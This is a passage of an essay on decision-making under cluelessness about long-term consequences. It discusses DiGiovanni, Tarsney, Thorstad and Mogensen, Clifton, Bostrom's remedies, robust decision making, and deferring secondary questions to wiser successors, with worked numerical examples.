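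They can avoid this by judging the two bets as a single plan. A funder could likewise look at all its grants together and choose some whose uncertain effects offset each other. This would help only with uncertainties the funder already knows about.

Another argument is that rough guesses are better than chance. If each project would gain or lose 100 units, someone who was right about 51% of them would gain an average of two units per project. DiGiovanni quotes a critic, Gregory Lewis, who thinks forecasters' record on hard geopolitical questions justifies some trust in similar guesses about which actions do more good. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has direct evidence of skill at judging total consequences. This objection is serious because most evidence about forecasting covers only a couple of years. It means the 51% is an assumption, though it doesn't show that the guesses are worthless.

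In June 2026, DiGiovanni asked for critiques of his argument, and the EA Forum later held an essay competition and a *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. One reply, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, accepts that many questions are difficult but rejects the stronger claim that nobody could realistically form a reasonable expectation about them, however carefully they investigated. The reply is right that difficulty alone proves very little. DiGiovanni's argument depends on a judgement that the difficulty is severe enough to leave every comparison open, and he hasn't measured how severe it is.

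In the comments on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness*, a reader proposed ignoring the problem. The reader argued that if people aren't clueless, they should do what seems best, and if they are, nothing else is better, so they might as well do it anyway. This works quite well for someone choosing between two projects who cares only about their consequences. It works less well for someone deciding whether to break a promise or give up a tenth of their income for the sake of the far future. Their other reasons still apply if they are clueless, so it matters how strong the altruistic reason is.

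### Effects that last and rules that ignore them

Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* deals with a more specific worry, which is that attempts to influence the far future will wash out. He compares a project that aims to prevent extinction with one that helps people today. Suppose the first project raises the probability that civilisation survives by a small amount, Δ. In each later year, there is a chance *r* that something will happen to make this difference irrelevant. For example, another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the project had saved. If a surviving civilisation produces value *v* every year, the expected benefit is roughly

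Δ × *v*/*r*

If civilisation spreads through space at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. With value *v* in the first year and *vt*³ in year *t*, the benefit becomes roughly

Δ × 6*v*/*r*⁴

Reducing *r* from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 makes the benefit ten times larger in the first case and 10,000 times larger in the second. So an effect that will very likely disappear eventually can still have enormous expected value.

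Tarsney concludes that the case for working on the far future looks strong for people who simply maximise expected value. But he also concludes that, on some views of the world, the case depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits, which many people wouldn't want to base their decisions on.

The model shows how an effect could last, but not whether it is good. If Δ might be anywhere from minus one in a billion to plus two in a billion, a smaller *r* increases both the possible harm and the possible benefit. Extinction is a good candidate for a lasting effect because extinct species don't come back. That doesn't tell us whether a particular grant makes extinction less likely, or whether the future it saves would be worth having.

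In *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), Thorstad and Mogensen defend simple rules that leave out most long-term effects. They distinguish a good decision from a good way of making decisions. A rule that ignores relevant information can be a rational way to decide if using the information would take too much effort or introduce too much error.

Suppose one of two projects does one unit more good than the other in the near term. Their long-term effects typically differ by about ten units, and either project is equally likely to do better in the long term. A forecast of this long-term difference is typically off by 100 units. Choosing the project with the better near-term effects does one unit more good on average than choosing the other. Adding the forecast at face value and choosing the project with the higher total gains only about 0.8 units. If the forecast were typically off by 30 units,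 adding it would gain about 2.5, so choosing by near-term effects alone makes sense only when forecasts are very poor.

This example assumes that the long-term effects are equally likely to favour either project, an assumption that complex cluelessness calls into question. DiGiovanni objects that someone who uses a simple rule still needs a reason to think it leads to better total consequences. That seems right if the aim is to maximise those consequences, but the rule may be a sensible way for a busy person to make everyday choices.

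Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, proposes a different aim, in which a donor sets aside, or brackets, the effects about which they are clueless and compares the rest. A bed net would then be worth buying because it protects a child from malaria. One problem is that there can be conflicting ways to decide which effects to set aside. DiGiovanni considers any way of grouping the effects arbitrary.

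Bracketing wouldn't necessarily rule out work on existential risk. A project that lowered the chance of extinction in the next few years by one in a billion would save about eight of today's eight billion people in expectation. A donor could compare that with the lives that bed nets would save for the same money, but they would still have to know that the project lowered the risk.

### Bostrom's partial remedies

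In his 2014 talk, Bostrom listed several things people could do if they suspected they were missing crucial considerations, including avoiding hasty, irrevocable steps, doing more analysis, and changing their minds less than a striking new argument seems to require. Suppose an argument implies that a project thought to be worth 100 units will instead do 100 units of harm. If 30% of such arguments later turn out to be mistaken in a way that restores the original conclusion, the project's expected value should fall to −40. The funder should still stop funding the project, but it has less reason to spend money opposing it than if the value were −100.

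Bostrom also recommended a "moral parliament" for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. They imagine a parliament where each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate what to do. For example, a foundation might give 50% of the seats to a theory focused on future generations, 30% to one focused on people alive today and 20% to one that strictly forbids deception. A simple vote might ignore the smallest group, but in a negotiation its delegates could support the foundation's research budget in return for a promise never to exaggerate a danger in its publicity.

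The parliament deals with uncertainty about values, but the delegates for future generations can't make much use of their half of the seats unless they know which projects would help. Bostrom therefore suggested that people who despair of working out what is best for the universe should give more weight to nearer and more convenient aims, at least until their views settle. This is better than pretending to know the answer, but it would move money away from existential security whenever the subject became confusing.

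His last suggestion was to build civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely. He thought this should mean improving people's tendency to use their powers well more than giving them extra powers. He admitted that this was vague and that a further crucial consideration could show it to be a mistake.

A government with better advisers, for example, might avoid blundering into a war, or might win an arms race that would otherwise have stalled. DiGiovanni's readers have discussed "commitment races", in which sophisticated actors hurry to bind themselves to threats before their rivals do. One reader, Elias Schmied, doubted that such dangers outweigh the obvious benefits of wisdom and cooperation. DiGiovanni doubts any plan to leave the problem to future people, because nobody can control precisely enough what they will inherit.

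Schmied's view seems more plausible for wisdom in general, since people who reason better are more likely to notice that they are making things worse. It is less convincing as a defence of any particular project, because a forecasting tool or a training course for officials increases what people can do but may not improve their judgement.

### Looking for where a plan fails

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for cases of "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities or the right model. The method starts with possible plans and looks for the conditions in which each would fail, whereas planners usually predict the future first and then choose the best plan for it.

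1. The people involved agree on their goals, the actions available, the main uncertainties and one or more models that connect them.
2. Analysts use a computer to test each plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without first deciding how likely each combination is.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which a plan does badly. A water plan might fail whenever rainfall drops sharply while demand keeps growing.
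4. They compare the plans and ask how likely those conditions would have to be before a different plan became the better choice.
5. They use what they have learned to improve the plans, often by adding steps to take if warning signs appear, and then test them again.

Analysts often measure a plan's "regret" in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. Here is an invented example for the foundation, with regrets in brackets:

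| Plan | The licensing law works | Laboratories move abroad | The technology stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back the law | 100 (0) | −300 (350) | −20 (25) |
| Stockpile protective equipment | 40 (60) | 50 (0) | 5 (0) |
| Do nothing | 0 (100) | 0 (50) | 0 (5) |

The stockpile's largest regret is 60, compared with 100 for doing nothing and 350 for the law. A cautious foundation could therefore choose the stockpile without agreeing on any probabilities. It would miss out on 60 units if the law would have worked, but it would do some good in all three futures.

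Now suppose someone thinks of a fourth future, in which the stockpile makes governments so complacent that it does 150 units of harm, while the other two plans have no effect. The stockpile's largest regret rises to 150, and doing nothing becomes the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The calculation was correct both times, but the first version left out a future that mattered.

Water planners can reduce this danger by using rainfall records and well-tested river models, but nobody has comparable records or models for existential risk. Robust decision making is still a good way to use a poor map, because it can expose fragile plans and show people which assumptions they disagree about. But it can't protect a plan from outcomes missing from the model, and testing a million combinations of the same few assumptions may give people false confidence that they have covered everything.

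### Leaving most questions to later people

A recent proposal would make the map much smaller by dividing cruxes into primary and secondary ones. If people get the primary cruxes right, later people will be able to get everything else right too, so the secondary cruxes can wait. At the highest level, the only primary cruxes might be preventing existential catastrophe and reaching a state in which humanity has thought carefully about what to do and is likely to act on its conclusions. This resembles Ord's long reflection.

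Suppose there are 20 secondary questions and humanity has to get all of them right. If people today would answer each correctly 70% of the time, independently, their chance of getting all 20 right would be less than one in 1,000. If wiser successors would be right 95% of the time, theirs would be about 36%. Even a project that slightly improved the chance of having such successors could be worth more than years of work on the 20 questions.

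MacAskill has suggested a related idea, "societal primary goods". The term echoes the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", which help people whatever they want to do with their lives. A student who doesn't know which career to choose can still be fairly sure that health and literacy will be useful. Similarly, a society that doesn't know what the best future is might look for conditions that would help it towards many different good futures. Low existential risk and the ability to correct mistakes are plausible examples.

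Both ideas reduce how much people have to know today, but people still have to know some things. Avoiding catastrophe is good only if the future it preserves is better than no future, which someone who expects astronomical suffering might deny. A society that can correct its mistakes can also abandon good decisions. A period of careful thought could end in agreement on a terrible idea, or in control by whoever was most willing to cheat.

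There is also more than one way to settle a primary crux. Humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe by slowing AI down until people can build it safely, or by using fairly capable systems to help control slightly more capable ones. Someone who agrees that preventing such a catastrophe is a primary crux still has to decide which approach to support, and a project that helps one could undermine the other.

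People could also put a question in the wrong group. For example, they might reasonably leave the question of how to divide the resources of space to wiser successors. If a few governments or companies have already claimed those resources by then, the successors may be unable to act on the right answer.
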